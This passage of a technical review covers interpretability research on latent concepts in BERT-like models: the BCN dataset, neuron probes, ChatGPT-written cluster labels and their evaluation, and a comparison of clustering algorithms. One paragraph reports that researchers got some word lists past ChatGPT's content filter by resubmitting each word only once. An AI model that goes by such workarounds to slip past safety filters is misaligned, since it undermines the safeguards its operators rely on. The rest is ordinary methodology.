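The clusters vary widely in size, and the smallest has 114 instances of only five different words. Anyone using BCN as a benchmark should consider the number of different words as well as the number of instances. They should also name the version they used, since QCRI now offers 1.7 million labelled tokens and 219 concepts and describes the dataset as growing.

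### The neuron case study

Dalvi and colleagues used BCN to look for neurons tied to a narrow concept, where a neuron is one of the numbers that make up BERT's vectors. They chose Muslim names as the concept and compared them with the general category "person" from the semantic tags.

Dalvi and colleagues took the 2,748 instances from BCN, added an equal number of randomly chosen other words, and split the data into 80 per cent for training and 10 per cent each for development and testing. They then applied linguistic correlation analysis, which trains a linear classifier and ranks neurons by the weight the classifier gives them. As few as 19 neurons were enough to recognise Muslim names, while "person" needed 74. They conclude that BCN helps researchers find specialised neurons, and suggest uses such as controlling a model's output or removing bias.

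They call the experiment preliminary, and there are several reasons why the smaller number may not indicate specialised neurons:

- The Muslim names come from only 106 different words, about 26 instances each. If the split was random, nearly every name in the test data also appeared in training, so the classifier could succeed by memorising names. Hewitt and Liang showed how easily probes do this.
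- The instances come from a linear classifier that was at least 97 per cent sure of them. They are therefore easy for a linear method to recognise by construction. The examples of "person" come from hand-tagged text and include the hard cases.
- The other words were chosen at random, so most of them probably weren't names. Neurons that respond to any personal name would separate the two groups quite well, without distinguishing Muslim names from others.

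A fairer comparison would use the same number of distinct words for both concepts, test on names that the classifier hadn't seen, and use other personal names as the contrast. Even then, it would show only which neurons carry the information. Testing whether BERT uses those neurons would require switching them off.

### What "novel" means

Both 2022 papers call some of their clusters novel concepts. Dalvi and colleagues use the term for clusters that don't strictly fit any predefined category. Their main examples are animal groups and demographic groups. Sajjad and colleagues use it for clusters whose shared meaning their categories don't capture. In both cases, a different choice of tag sets would give a different list of novel concepts.

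Cricket, medical conditions and places in Germany are new only in that neither the part-of-speech tags nor the semantic tags include them. An atlas or an encyclopedia would include most of them. The annotation procedure can't produce a concept that is new to people, because it counts anything unfamiliar among the 36 uninterpretable clusters.

In program code, a parser can tag every token by its place in the syntax tree. With those tags, *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* left only 22 of CodeBERT's 350 final-layer clusters (6 per cent) unmatched at the 90 per cent threshold, compared with about half for the English-only models. Part of the difference may come from broad tags such as "identifier", which are easy to match, but it also suggests that the unmatched share depends heavily on how completely the tags cover the text. The same study still found clusters that combine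 control flow, error handling and the use of identifiers and fit no single tag.

Groupings that cut across human categories are better evidence that a model organises language in its own way than groupings that subdivide them. Splitting "person" into footballers and actors only adds detail to a category that people already use, whereas the ConceptX cluster that combines place names with their adjectives crosses the boundary between nouns and adjectives. Michael and colleagues also report departures from existing annotations, but one of their main examples, a preference for fine distinctions among the roles of a verb's main participants, again only adds detail.

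Two checks could help show whether the uninterpretable clusters are more than noise. The first is to look at which tokens the model predicts next. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators saw only the words and their sentences, but when Specht and colleagues labelled clusters automatically, they also supplied the ten next tokens that the model predicted most often. Those tokens might have explained some groups that look arbitrary from the words alone. The second is to cluster another sample of text, since noise shouldn't produce the same group twice. Dalvi and colleagues report neither check for the 36 clusters.

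## Naming clusters with language models

Dalvi and colleagues needed three annotators to label 279 clusters, and ConceptX alone produced 84,000. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) used ChatGPT to label clusters instead. People judged its labels about as good as the hand-made ones, or better, in three out of four cases. But ChatGPT saw only the words in each cluster, so a label can describe those words well without explaining why the model being studied grouped them.

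### The prompt

Mousi and colleagues sampled and clustered the words as in ConceptX, but with K = 600. They sent ChatGPT each cluster's word list with the request "Give a short and concise label that best describes the following list of words", and included no example labels. They set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick its most probable next token, so the same list should nearly always get the same label. An earlier wording produced answers with unwanted illustrations, so they added an instruction to return only the label.

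Mousi and colleagues gave ChatGPT no sentences, vectors, or information about the model or layer. They left out the sentences to save money, whereas Dalvi and colleagues' annotators had read the words in the sentences they came from.

### How people judged the labels

The evaluation used clusters from BCN, the hand-labelled set from BERT's last layer. Three evaluators saw each cluster as a word cloud, along with sample sentences and ChatGPT's label. The counts below use the majority verdict for each cluster.

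| Question | Verdicts | Agreement (Fleiss's κ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the label acceptable? | 244 yes, 25 no | 0.71 |
| If so, is it accurate or imprecise? | 181 accurate, 60 imprecise | 0.34 |
| How does it compare with the BCN label? | ChatGPT better 82, equal 121, BCN better 58, no majority 8 | 0.56 |

The paper reports 0.31 for the second question in its text but 0.34 in its table. With either value, the evaluators often disagreed about which labels were accurate, so the count of 181 is uncertain. If correct, it means that ChatGPT gave an accurate label to 67 per cent of the 269 clusters.

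Mousi and colleagues report that evaluators judged ChatGPT's labels equal to or better than the human labels in 75.5 per cent of cases, but most of those cases were ties. When the evaluators had a preference, they chose ChatGPT's label 59 per cent of the time. The human labels, from BCN, are codes, while ChatGPT writes phrases such as "Terms related to ice hockey". The evaluators could therefore easily tell the two apart, and some of their preference may be for readable English.

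The evaluation covers 269 clusters, ten fewer than BCN's 279. The earlier annotators could not interpret 26 of them, compared with 36 in the BERT study. The ten missing clusters may therefore all be uninterpretable, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Content filters and the preference for meaning

Mousi and colleagues examined the 58 clusters for which the BCN label was better and found that a content filter had blocked the request for ten of them, including a cluster of words about crime and assault. They also could not get a label for a cluster of racial slurs in a model trained to detect hate speech. Sending each word once, instead of once per occurrence, got some blocked lists past the filter but made labels less meaningful in general. The filters are a particular problem for research on bias, which needs labels for these clusters.

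In another eight cases, the words shared a grammatical or spelling property and ChatGPT looked for a shared meaning. It labelled a cluster of third-person singular verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles". The overall distribution shows the same preference:

| Type of label | ChatGPT | BCN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| Lexical | 1.1% | 16.7% |
| Morphological | 3.0% | 3.0% |
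| Syntactic | none | 2.2% |
| Uninterpretable | 3.3% | 9.7% |

ChatGPT's column adds up to only 93 per cent. The ten blocked requests would account for about half of the gap.

The syntactic labels are missing because BCN's syntactic label is for words that open a sentence, and a word list doesn't show where in a sentence each word appeared. ChatGPT labeled one cluster of sentence-opening words "Numerical data".

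The lexical labels are less clearly a failure. People labelled several clusters as hyphenated words, while ChatGPT labelled them "Tennis Scores", "Football scores" or "US political party affiliations by state and district", which are arguably more informative. These clusters have both a form and a topic, and asking for one short label forces a choice between them. Mousi and colleagues also asked for three keywords, to get several labels as in BCN, but ChatGPT often just returned members of the cluster, such as three players' surnames for a cluster of baseball players.

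### Which errors better prompts repair

Prompting ChatGPT for a letter string common to the words, or "NA" if there was none, corrected every label it had got wrong in the spelling-based clusters. It had also labelled one cluster "Surnames with 'Mc' prefix", although some of the names had no such prefix. When prompted for a common part of speech from the Penn Treebank, it changed the label to "Proper Nouns". The new label is correct but omits that the names are Irish, a description Mousi and colleagues would also have accepted.

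These prompts help only if the analyst knows which clusters need them. Running every prompt on every cluster would avoid that problem, but the analyst would then have to choose among several answers. The "NA" option, which the standard prompt lacks, is useful because it lets the model indicate that it found nothing.

Adding ten sentences of context improved 11 of the 40 remaining errors according to the paper's main text, or 9 of 38 according to its appendix. ChatGPT labelled a cluster of cricket scores "Numerical Data" without the sentences and "Cricket Scores" with them. (A figure caption lists this cluster as one that context did not fix, but the text explicitly states that it did.) Context did not help with a cluster that people had labelled as US rock bands and artists.

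ChatGPT also gave the same kind of label to clusters of money figures, percentages and baseball scores until it was given the sentences they came from. BERT's separation of percentages from sums of money was a main example of the information that contextual vectors add to a part-of-speech tag. A labeller can't recover that distinction from numbers like "2.4" and "3.1" alone.

### When a word list is enough

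Mousi and colleagues published statistics for 62 of BERT's clusters, and these suggest when context matters. The sample contains ten occurrences of each word, so one can calculate how many of them ended up in the same cluster.

| BERT layer | Clusters listed | Occurrences per different word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 22 | 9.9 to 10 |
| 9 | 14 | 4.9 to 9.3 |
| 12 | 26 | 1.3 to 8.7 |

In layer 3, the listed clusters contain nearly every occurrence of their words, so the word list describes them completely. In layer 12, a cluster can contain only a small fraction of its words' occurrences. The cluster "Sports commentary terms" has 250 occurrences of 181 different words, which occur 1,810 times in the sample. The other 1,560 occurrences must be in other clusters, and the word list doesn't show what distinguishes the 250. Mousi and colleagues chose these clusters for a different experiment, so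 the clusters may not be typical, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that context gradually separates the uses of a word.

Labels based on the word list therefore capture meaning most reliably in the low layers. But these layers also have the most clusters based on shared letters, which the standard prompt labels poorly.

### Transformers Concept-Net

Mousi and colleagues used ChatGPT to build Transformers Concept-Net (TCN), a public set of 39,000 labelled clusters. The clusters come from BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ALBERT and XLM-R. The total equals 5 models × 13 layers × 600 clusters, counting the embedding layer, which suggests that ChatGPT labelled every cluster. (Some of ALBERT's cluster numbers are above 600, though, so the settings may have varied.)

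The human evaluation covered 269 clusters from the last layer of one model, under 1 per cent of TCN's total, so the error rate for other layers and models is unknown. It could well be higher for XLM-R, where a quarter of ConceptX's clusters matched a suffix.

#### Probes for narrow concepts

The first use of TCN is to train probes for concepts that no hand-tagged text covers. Mousi and colleagues took the sentences behind a cluster, extracted the vectors of its words and trained a linear classifier to separate them from other words. They published results for 17 concepts in BERT's last layer, including these:

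| Concept | Accuracy | Selectivity | Accuracy on the control task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female names and titles | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Spanish male names | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Cities and universities in the southeastern US | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Names of people and places in the Middle East | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.91 |

The last column is accuracy minus selectivity, which is the accuracy on the control task. Across all 17 concepts, accuracy averages 0.97 on the real task and 0.79 on the control task. Mousi and colleagues cite selectivity as a check that the probes don't memorise words. But if the control task follows Hewitt and Liang, with a chance level of 0.5 for a yes/no question, the probes memorised a good deal. The southeastern US concept has only 21 different words, so most probably appear in both the training and the test data.

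A more basic problem is that the clusters come from the same vectors that the probe classifies. Ward's method has already grouped these vectors by distance, so a linear classifier should usually be able to separate a cluster from other words. The probe would be just as accurate if ChatGPT had given the cluster an unrelated label, so its accuracy provides almost no evidence that the label is correct.

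The same test is less circular when run on other models. Mousi and colleagues trained probes for the 17 BERT concepts on the vectors of four other models. Accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 in XLNet and from 0.91 to 1.00 in ALBERT, so words that BERT groups together are mostly easy to separate from others in these models too. This is some evidence that the groups aren't specific to BERT, although a probe that memorises words would do well on any model.

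#### Neurons for narrow concepts

The second use is to find neurons connected with a concept. Mousi and colleagues used Probeless, a method by Antverg and Belinkov that trains no classifier. It gives neuron n a score for concept C:

R(n, C) = μ(C) − μ(Ĉ)

where μ(C) is the neuron's average activation on the concept's words, and μ(Ĉ) is its average on a random set. They ranked the neurons by this score.

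Mousi and colleagues used ChatGPT to label clusters from a BERT model fine-tuned on part-of-speech tagging. ChatGPT labeled 17 of the clusters as types of adverbs, such as adverbs of time, frequency or degree. The researchers compared the top ten neurons for each of these clusters with the top ten for adverbs in general.

| General concept | Clusters | Average overlap of the top ten neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
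| Adverbs | 17 | 36% |
| Nouns | 13 | 28% |
| Numbers | 17 | 23% |
| Adjectives | 17 | 21% |

The overlaps are far above chance, since two random sets of ten from BERT's 768 neurons would overlap by about 1.3 per cent on average. They conclude that the neurons for a general concept are spread among those for its subtypes. But the score isn't scaled by how much a neuron normally varies, so a few neurons with large values could reach the top ten for many unrelated concepts. Comparing the rankings for adverbs and, say, numbers would have shown whether this happened.

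Some labels in this experiment are also too general to distinguish clusters of the same kind, a weakness that the human evaluation could miss. Ten of the 13 noun clusters have the label "Nouns". Of the 17 number clusters, 14 have labels such as "Numerical data", "List of numbers" or "Numeric quantities", and the other three have labels about prices or money. Each label is probably true of its cluster, so an evaluator who saw one at a time might well accept it.

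### What goes into the prompt now

More recent projects give the labelling model more information. Specht and colleagues prompted Mistral-Small-24B with a cluster's most typical tokens, the sentences containing four of them, and the next tokens predicted by the studied model. When early prompts in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* left out context, the labelling model called "<" an "Opening Bracket" where it marked a type constraint. Yu and colleagues have a language model explain a cluster in relation to one particular input, rather than name it.

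Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, named clusters of text spans. They recorded the middle-layer states of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B while it solved maths problems. A small network learned to compress these states into 128 numbers from which it could predict the next state. They sorted the compressed states into 64 clusters with k-means, then merged the clusters into 12 groups. GPT-5.4 Thinking read unbroken stretches of text from each cluster and wrote a name and a one-sentence description. They instructed it to choose names that distinguished each cluster from the others, which addresses the "Numerical data" problem.

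The clusters correspond to phases of the work, such as restating the problem, manipulating symbols and checking candidate answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu formed the clusters on one set of solutions, named them on a second and tested them on a third, so the names could not simply describe the test examples. On 100 test solutions, the sequences of named clusters averaged 5.74 out of 10 on their interpretability score. When they clustered the raw vectors in the same way, the solutions switched between clusters at seemingly arbitrary points, and the clusters mostly reflected individual words.

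The choice of examples matters as well as their number. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) measured how much GPT-4's labels changed when the prompt contained fewer of a cluster's main concepts. It compared labels by the similarity of their vectors, where 1 means identical. Repeating the full prompt, which had 16 concepts, gave a similarity of 0.983. Similarity to the full prompt's labels fell to 0.926 with four concepts and 0.874 with one. The drop was steady, but its size is hard to judge without the score for two unrelated labels.

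Prompts often use the members closest to a cluster's centre, which can make the cluster look more coherent than it is. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 could pick out the one sentence in five that came from a different cluster, where guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The model succeeded about 94 per cent of the time when the other four sentences were central members, and 72 to 77 per cent when they were random members. A label written from the central members may therefore not fit the outer ones.

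### Does the label describe the model?

ChatGPT labelled 21 of the 26 clusters that BCN's annotators had found uninterpretable. Mousi and colleagues consider this a success and credit ChatGPT's ability to analyse large amounts of text. Their three examples (motorsport terms, US state abbreviations and education-related terms) are specific enough for a reader to check, and the human annotators probably missed some real themes.

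But a language model can produce a label for almost any list of words, and this evaluation, like the one by Dalvi and colleagues, had no control with random words, so we can't tell how many of the 21 labels reflect a real grouping. The same problem affects the 244 acceptable labels, but less, since people had independently found a theme in most of those clusters.

The concern isn't limited to word lists. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that automatic descriptions scored about as well on randomised models as on trained ones. It argues that a good average score isn't evidence that the features of trained models contain more than those of randomised models, but it doesn't rule out that they do. A description can correctly summarise which words activate a feature even when the feature exists only because similar inputs produce similar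 vectors.

One way to deal with this is to drop incoherent clusters before naming them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) grouped short text tags into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 that a language model judged incoherent. It then labelled the rest and merged those whose labels expressed nearly the same idea. Its clusters contain tags rather than a model's vectors, but both steps would work on TCN. Merging would show how many of the "List of names" clusters are duplicates and how many only look like duplicates because their labels are vague.

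### Tests that a label can fail

A good test of a label is whether someone can use it to predict something the labelling model hasn't seen. In the most common test for neurons and sparse autoencoder features, as Feldhus and Kopf describe it, a second language model reads the label and a new text, then predicts how strongly the neuron or feature will respond to each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. When OpenAI researchers ran this test on GPT-2 XL in 2023, with GPT-4 writing the labels, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher.

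*C²R* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, uses a simpler version with a yes/no answer. One model describes a feature, another uses the description to predict whether the feature will respond to unseen examples, and human annotators do the same task for comparison. This would suit clusters because an occurrence either belongs to a cluster or doesn't.

*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) contains a stricter test, although its clusters group whole texts by topic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote each label from a cluster's central members and from examples of neighbouring clusters that the label had to exclude. A judge then saw all 64 labels and assigned each held-out text to one of them. It chose the right cluster 56 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for guessing. The errors could come from the labels, the clusters or the judge, so 56 per cent probably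 underestimates the quality of the labels. On BERT's 14 clusters of numbers, whose labels are interchangeable, a judge in the same test would do little better than guess among the 14.

The scoring formula matters too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether common scores can distinguish a correct concept from one that is too generic, and from one that is missing some of its correct examples. Most of the scores failed at least one test. Mousi and colleagues asked evaluators whether a label was acceptable for the words shown, and this question has a similar weakness. "Nouns" fits every word in a cluster of professions, but the evaluators never saw the thousands of nouns outside the cluster that the label fits equally well.

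To test the label "Spanish male names" fairly, one could collect new sentences with Spanish male names that weren't in the sample and compute the names' vectors at the same layer. If the label is right, most should fall into the cluster, while Spanish female names and Italian male names should mostly fall outside it. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the result comes from shared spelling. Mousi and colleagues report no test of this kind for TCN, and *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* likewise relies partly on language models to judge whether its concepts are interpretable.

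Even a label that passes validation would describe only which words the model groups together. Feldhus and Kopf consider tests of the output the most rigorous, such as artificially strengthening a feature and checking whether the model's text changes in line with the description. They note that most automated scores still measure correlation. They also ask whether language models that write descriptions favour simple categories, such as city names, over grammatical relations. ChatGPT did in 2023, giving lexical labels to about 1 per cent of clusters, compared with 17 per cent for people. Newer models may be better at noticing word form, but they still need a prompt that contains the relevant evidence.

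## Faster clustering, larger models and the shape of concepts

Ward's method, which builds clusters by repeated merging, can handle only about 250,000 vectors on a machine with 500 GB of memory. Hawasly and colleagues compared it with k-means and the Leaders algorithm, which can both process more data. K-means needed far less memory and scored best on their measure of quality. But it works best when clusters are round and similar in size, and there is evidence that a language model's concepts are neither.

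### How k-means works

K-means keeps one centre for each of the K clusters and improves the centres in rounds:

1. Pick K starting centres, for example by choosing K of the vectors at random.
2. Assign every vector to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its vectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

A round of k-means never increases the total spread, which Ward's method is also designed to keep low. But k-means can move a vector to another cluster in any round, while Ward's method can never undo a merger.

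On the points 0, 4, 7 and 11 with K = 2, Ward's method ends with a spread of 24.7, when the lowest possible is 16. If k-means starts with centres at 4 and 7, it assigns 0 and 4 to the first centre and 7 and 11 to the second. The centres then move to 2 and 9, and the spread is 16.

If k-means starts with centres at 0 and 4, it puts 0 in its own cluster and groups the other three points around a new centre at 7.33. The point at 4 is 3.33 from that centre and 4 from 0, so no point changes cluster, and k-means stops with a spread of 24.7, the same as Ward's method. Analysts therefore run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest spread. Hawasly and colleagues used ten starts.

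### How the Leaders algorithm works

The Leaders algorithm reduces the number of vectors so that Ward's method can handle them. In its usual form, it goes through the vectors once, in any order. If a vector lies within a distance τ of an existing leader, it becomes that leader's follower. Otherwise it becomes a new leader. Each leader and its followers form a group, and Ward's method then clusters the group means.

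With the points 0, 1, 5, 6 and 20 and τ = 2, the leaders are 0, 5 and 20. Ward's method then clusters the three group means (0.5, 5.5 and 20) instead of the five original points.

The result depends on the order of the data. For example, with the points 0, 2 and 4 and τ = 2, if 2 comes first, 0 and 4 both follow it. But if the order is 0, 2, 4, 2 follows 0 and 4 becomes a second leader. The result also depends on τ, which has no obvious right value. Hawasly and colleagues searched for a τ that reduced their data to between 220,000 and 250,000 means, about as many as Ward's method could handle.

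Condensing the data also changes how much each region of the space counts. They used scikit-learn's version of Ward's method, which cannot weight input points, so a mean of 50 similar vectors probably counted the same as a single isolated vector. This would reduce the influence of very common words.

### Memory and time

Ward's method needs memory proportional to n², where n is the number of vectors. K-means needs memory proportional to n(D + K), where D is the length of each vector, because it stores the vectors and at most K distances for each. For 906,000 vectors of 768 numbers and K = 600, that comes to:

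906,000 × (768 + 600) ≈ 1.24 billion numbers

Storing the vectors takes about 5 GB at 4 bytes per number, or 10 GB at 8 bytes. The 600 centres add less than 4 MB. A full distance table for Ward's method would take 6.6 terabytes for the same vectors. Hawasly and colleagues measured a peak of 13.6 GB for k-means, more than both estimates, probably because the program makes working copies.

Compared with Ward's method, k-means reduces memory use more than running time. Ward's method computes about 30 billion distances for 245,000 vectors before its first merger. K-means computes about 544 million distances per round for 906,000 vectors and 600 clusters, but it repeats its rounds for each of the ten starts. The table gives the time and memory measured for one layer of BERT on text with part-of-speech tags.

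| Method | Vectors | Peak memory | Processor time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ward | 245,000 | 450 GB | 13.8 hours |
| Leaders, then Ward | 906,000 | 421 GB | 14.2 hours |
| K-means | 906,000 | 14 GB | 9.0 hours |

The time for Leaders excludes the search for τ. Leaders saves hardly any memory here because Hawasly and colleagues chose τ to use up the memory they had. Its benefit is that all 906,000 vectors influence the result.

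### Judging quality on fine-tuned models

Comparing the quality of the three methods is harder, because nobody knows the correct clusters in a language model. Hawasly and colleagues therefore fine-tuned BERT to predict tags for each word. Earlier studies had found that such training reorganises a model's upper layers around the categories of the task, so a good clustering method should recover those categories, at least in those layers. When Hawasly and colleagues checked this, the number of clusters that matched a tag had risen substantially in BERT's upper layers.

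They did this for parts of speech, semantic tags and CCG supertags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. In each case they clustered words from the task's hand-tagged training text. They set K to 600, far more than the number of parts of speech, because a tag such as "adverb" can contain several smaller groups. A cluster matched a tag if at least 95 per cent of its words had that tag (θ = 0.95). The combined score is the average of alignment and coverage.

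| Parts of speech, BERT's last layer | Vectors | Alignment | Coverage | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ward | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 0.54 |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | 0.60 |
| Leaders, then Ward | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 0.67 |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 0.72 |

The amount of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On the same 245,000 vectors, switching from Ward's method to k-means raised the score by 0.06. Running k-means on the full data raised its score by another 0.12, and Ward's method gained 0.13 when Leaders made it possible to use all the data.

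K-means also did best on the other two tasks in the last layer. For semantic tags, the score rose from 0.49 with Ward's method to 0.59 with k-means on the same data, and to 0.68 with k-means on the full data. For supertags, the differences were small (0.45, 0.47 and 0.51, in the same order), and Leaders was slightly ahead of k-means in layers 10 and 11. Hawasly and colleagues suggest that merging clusters step by step into a tree suits supertags because supertags are also built hierarchically.

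They repeated the part-of-speech test on RoBERTa and XLM-R. K-means scored 0.67 on RoBERTa, compared with 0.58 for Leaders and 0.51 for Ward's method, but on XLM-R it tied with Leaders at 0.60. Ward's method again had only 245,000 vectors, so its lower scores partly reflect the smaller sample.

### Does a higher score mean better clusters?

On the same part-of-speech data, k-means and Ward's method each matched 27 of 45 tags, a coverage of 60.0 per cent. If all 600 clusters count towards alignment, k-means produced about 74 more clusters that matched a tag than Ward's method did.

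K-means could produce more matches just by dividing a large group into more pieces. If one method divides 20,000 singular nouns into 10 clusters and another divides them into 40, the second has 30 more matches, although it separates nouns from verbs no better. On data that both methods clustered, Hawasly and colleagues found that k-means produced more medium-sized clusters (a median of 319 words, compared with 275), while Ward's method produced more small clusters and a few very large ones. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. It would help to know what share of all words lie in matching clusters. For semantic tags, coverage also rose, from 50.7 to 59.7 per cent, so that improvement doesn't come only from dividing groups into more pieces.

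The test may also favour k-means because it uses fine-tuned models. Training a model to tag words probably pulls words with the same tag together in the last layer, making the groups more compact than in an ordinary model. The original reason for clustering was to find groups that have no tag, and agreement with existing tags can't show which method does that better. Hawasly and colleagues acknowledge that their score may miss other aspects of quality. The evidence supports k-means as the practical choice for large samples, but it doesn't show that k-means describes the model's own groupings better.

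### First results on Llama-2 and on phrases

With the memory problem solved, Hawasly and colleagues applied k-means to Meta's Llama-2-7B (2023) and to its chat version, which Meta trained further for conversation. They clustered layers 0, 3, 10, 20 and 32 of each model and compared the clusters with parts of speech. The chat version's clusters matched fewer tags in the early layers and slightly more in the later ones, but the researchers call the difference not very significant.

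The base model's score of 0.41 at layer 20 isn't comparable with BERT's 0.72, because nobody had fine-tuned Llama-2 to tag words. Hawasly and colleagues think that prompting the chat model to classify words by part of speech might raise its score, but they didn't test this.

They also looked at phrases, because tasks such as judging a film review depend on word sequences like "The acting is great!". They counted the phrases of two to five words in the clusters of a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences. K-means clusters contained many more phrases than Ward clusters. Some of them were clearly positive or negative.

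Hawasly and colleagues acknowledge that both experiments are preliminary. They kept K at 600 for Llama-2 without testing other values, used one set of tags, and didn't have people read the clusters. In the phrase comparison, they don't say whether the two algorithms clustered the same amount of text, and a larger sample would contain more phrases regardless of the algorithm. Neighbouring words also share most of their context, so their vectors may be similar even when the words don't form a meaningful phrase. A control with random word sequences would show how many phrases to expect from this effect alone.

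### Round clusters and irregular ones

K-means assigns each vector to the nearest centre, so the border between two clusters lies halfway between their centres. This works well only when clusters are round and about equally large.

K-means can cut a long group of points in two and join part of it to a small group nearby. For example, the long group might have points at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and the small group at 13 and 14. The only wide gap is between 10 and 13, but a split there has a spread of 110.5. The best split for k-means with K = 2 separates the points from 0 to 6 from all the others, and has a spread of only 66.8.

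Some evidence suggests that clusters in BERT are not round. Dalvi and colleagues added new words to their hand-labelled clusters by assigning each word's vector to the nearest cluster mean, as K-means does in every iteration. This worked less well than logistic regression, and they attributed the difference to the clusters' irregular shapes.

"Irregular" may be too strong a word, though. Nearest-mean assignment and logistic regression both draw a flat border between any two clusters. A vector x is nearest to the mean μₖ that maximises 2μₖ·x − ‖μₖ‖², which is linear in x, as in logistic regression. Logistic regression can also tilt and shift the border to suit the data, and its precision was 75 per cent on held-out words, so flat borders can separate most of the clusters reasonably well. The simplest explanation is that the clusters differ in size and stretch in different directions. They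 need not be curved or tangled.

*Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* provides clearer evidence about size. It clustered vectors for spoken words, aiming for one cluster per distinct word. In any language, a few words are very frequent and most are rare (Zipf's law), so the correct clusters differ enormously in size. The study set K to 8,372, the true number of distinct words in its 4.5 hours of English speech.

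| English speech, true word boundaries | Consistency within clusters | Keeping the same word together | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | 87.9 | 26.1 | 40.3 |
| Bottom-up merging, average linkage | 91.3 | 52.7 | 66.8 |
| Graph clustering | 90.4 | 54.2 | 67.9 |

The k-means clusters were nearly as consistent as the others, but they were all similar in size, and frequent words were spread across many of them. Graph clustering, which links similar pairs of vectors and then divides the network into communities, did about as well as merging. The advantage over k-means also held for Afrikaans and French.

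Only part of this applies to latent concepts. The tendency of k-means to even out cluster sizes comes from the algorithm, so it should also affect text, and the cluster sizes that Hawasly and colleagues report are consistent with this. But the speech study offers little support for Ward's method. It merged clusters by the average distance between their members, and according to the study, Ward's criterion favours compact clusters, as k-means does. Speech clusters can also be compared with the known distribution of vocabulary, but nobody knows how large a model's concepts should be.

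Uneven word frequencies matter more once researchers use the full data. The 2022 ConceptX study kept at most ten occurrences of each word, but k-means can cluster every occurrence. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of 906,000 words, its 45,000 occurrences would fill 30 clusters of average size. We would learn little from these clusters, and the score would leave out many of them because it only includes clusters with more than five different words. Hawasly and colleagues don't say whether such clusters are still included in the total.

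### How much of a cluster is just the word

Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024), in *To Word Senses and Beyond*, measured how much clusters reveal beyond the identity of the word. They used 52,997 occurrences of 1,560 English nouns from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the WordNet sense of each word. They clustered vectors for these occurrences from a larger BERT model, averaged over layers 14 to 17 of its 24. Two words share a concept if they have a sense in common, as "test" and "trial" do in "a test of strength" and "a trial of skill". The occurrences cover 3,855 concepts.

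The F₁ score combines precision, which is low when words share a cluster without sharing a concept, and recall, which is low when words that share a concept end up in separate clusters. The last column covers only concepts that at least two different words express.

| Method | F₁, all concepts | F₁, concepts with several words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One cluster per word, ignoring context | 0.61 | 0.50 |
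| Perfect division into senses, no synonyms joined | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| K-means on all occurrences | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Bottom-up merging on all occurrences | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| K-means, first within each word, then across words | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Bottom-up merging, first within each word, then across words | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Clustering all occurrences at once, the closest equivalent to the method used on BERT in 2022, does no better than giving each word its own cluster. That baseline is hard to beat because 88 per cent of the concepts appear with only one word in this data. On the other 12 per cent, clustering scores clearly higher than the baseline, so the clusters contain information about meaning that different words share.

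Liétard and colleagues got the best results by clustering in two stages. They first clustered the occurrences of each word separately, then averaged each group and clustered the averages. Like the Leaders algorithm, this reduces the number of points before the main clustering, but it uses word identity to do so. It raised the precision of bottom-up merging from 0.61 to 0.75 without lowering recall.

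Liétard and colleagues also read 123 of the resulting clusters that contained at least two words. Of the two-word clusters, 42 per cent consisted of synonyms and 26 per cent of words that were only related, such as words on the same topic. Of the clusters with four or more words, 17 per cent consisted of synonyms and 48 per cent of related words. At most 8 per cent made no sense, such as "child" with "idea". The ConceptX clusters contain at least 25 different words on average, so they probably correspond to topics and word classes more than to dictionary senses. The ConceptX study's cap on occurrences avoids clusters of one frequent word, but its clusters are too broad to test whether BERT represents two words as synonyms.

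This comparison of algorithms contradicts the one by Hawasly and colleagues. In all four comparisons that clustered across words, merging did better than k-means on the full data and at least as well on synonyms. Liétard and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors do not form the nearly round clusters that k-means assumes. Shape may not be the only reason, because their merging method also chose the number of clusters by a distance threshold, while k-means had a fixed number. When they clustered each word separately without the second stage, k-means scored higher (0.71 against 0.67). Which algorithm is better seems to depend on the task, and dictionary senses are much finer distinctions than the 45 parts of speech.

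### One occurrence, several properties

A more basic objection to k-means, Ward's method and Leaders is that they assign each occurrence of a word to exactly one cluster, even though it can have several properties at once. In "she ordered two crêpes", the word "crêpes" is plural, French and about food.

Suppose each of these properties shifts a word's vector by a fixed amount in its own direction, and that the three directions are at right angles. Let food shift the vector by 3, French by 2 and plural by 1. The squared distance between two words is then the sum of the squared shifts for the properties on which they differ:

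| Pair | They differ in | Squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "crêpes" and "crêpe" | Plural | 1 |
| "crêpes" and "burgers" | French | 4 |
| "crêpes" and "berets" | Food | 9 |

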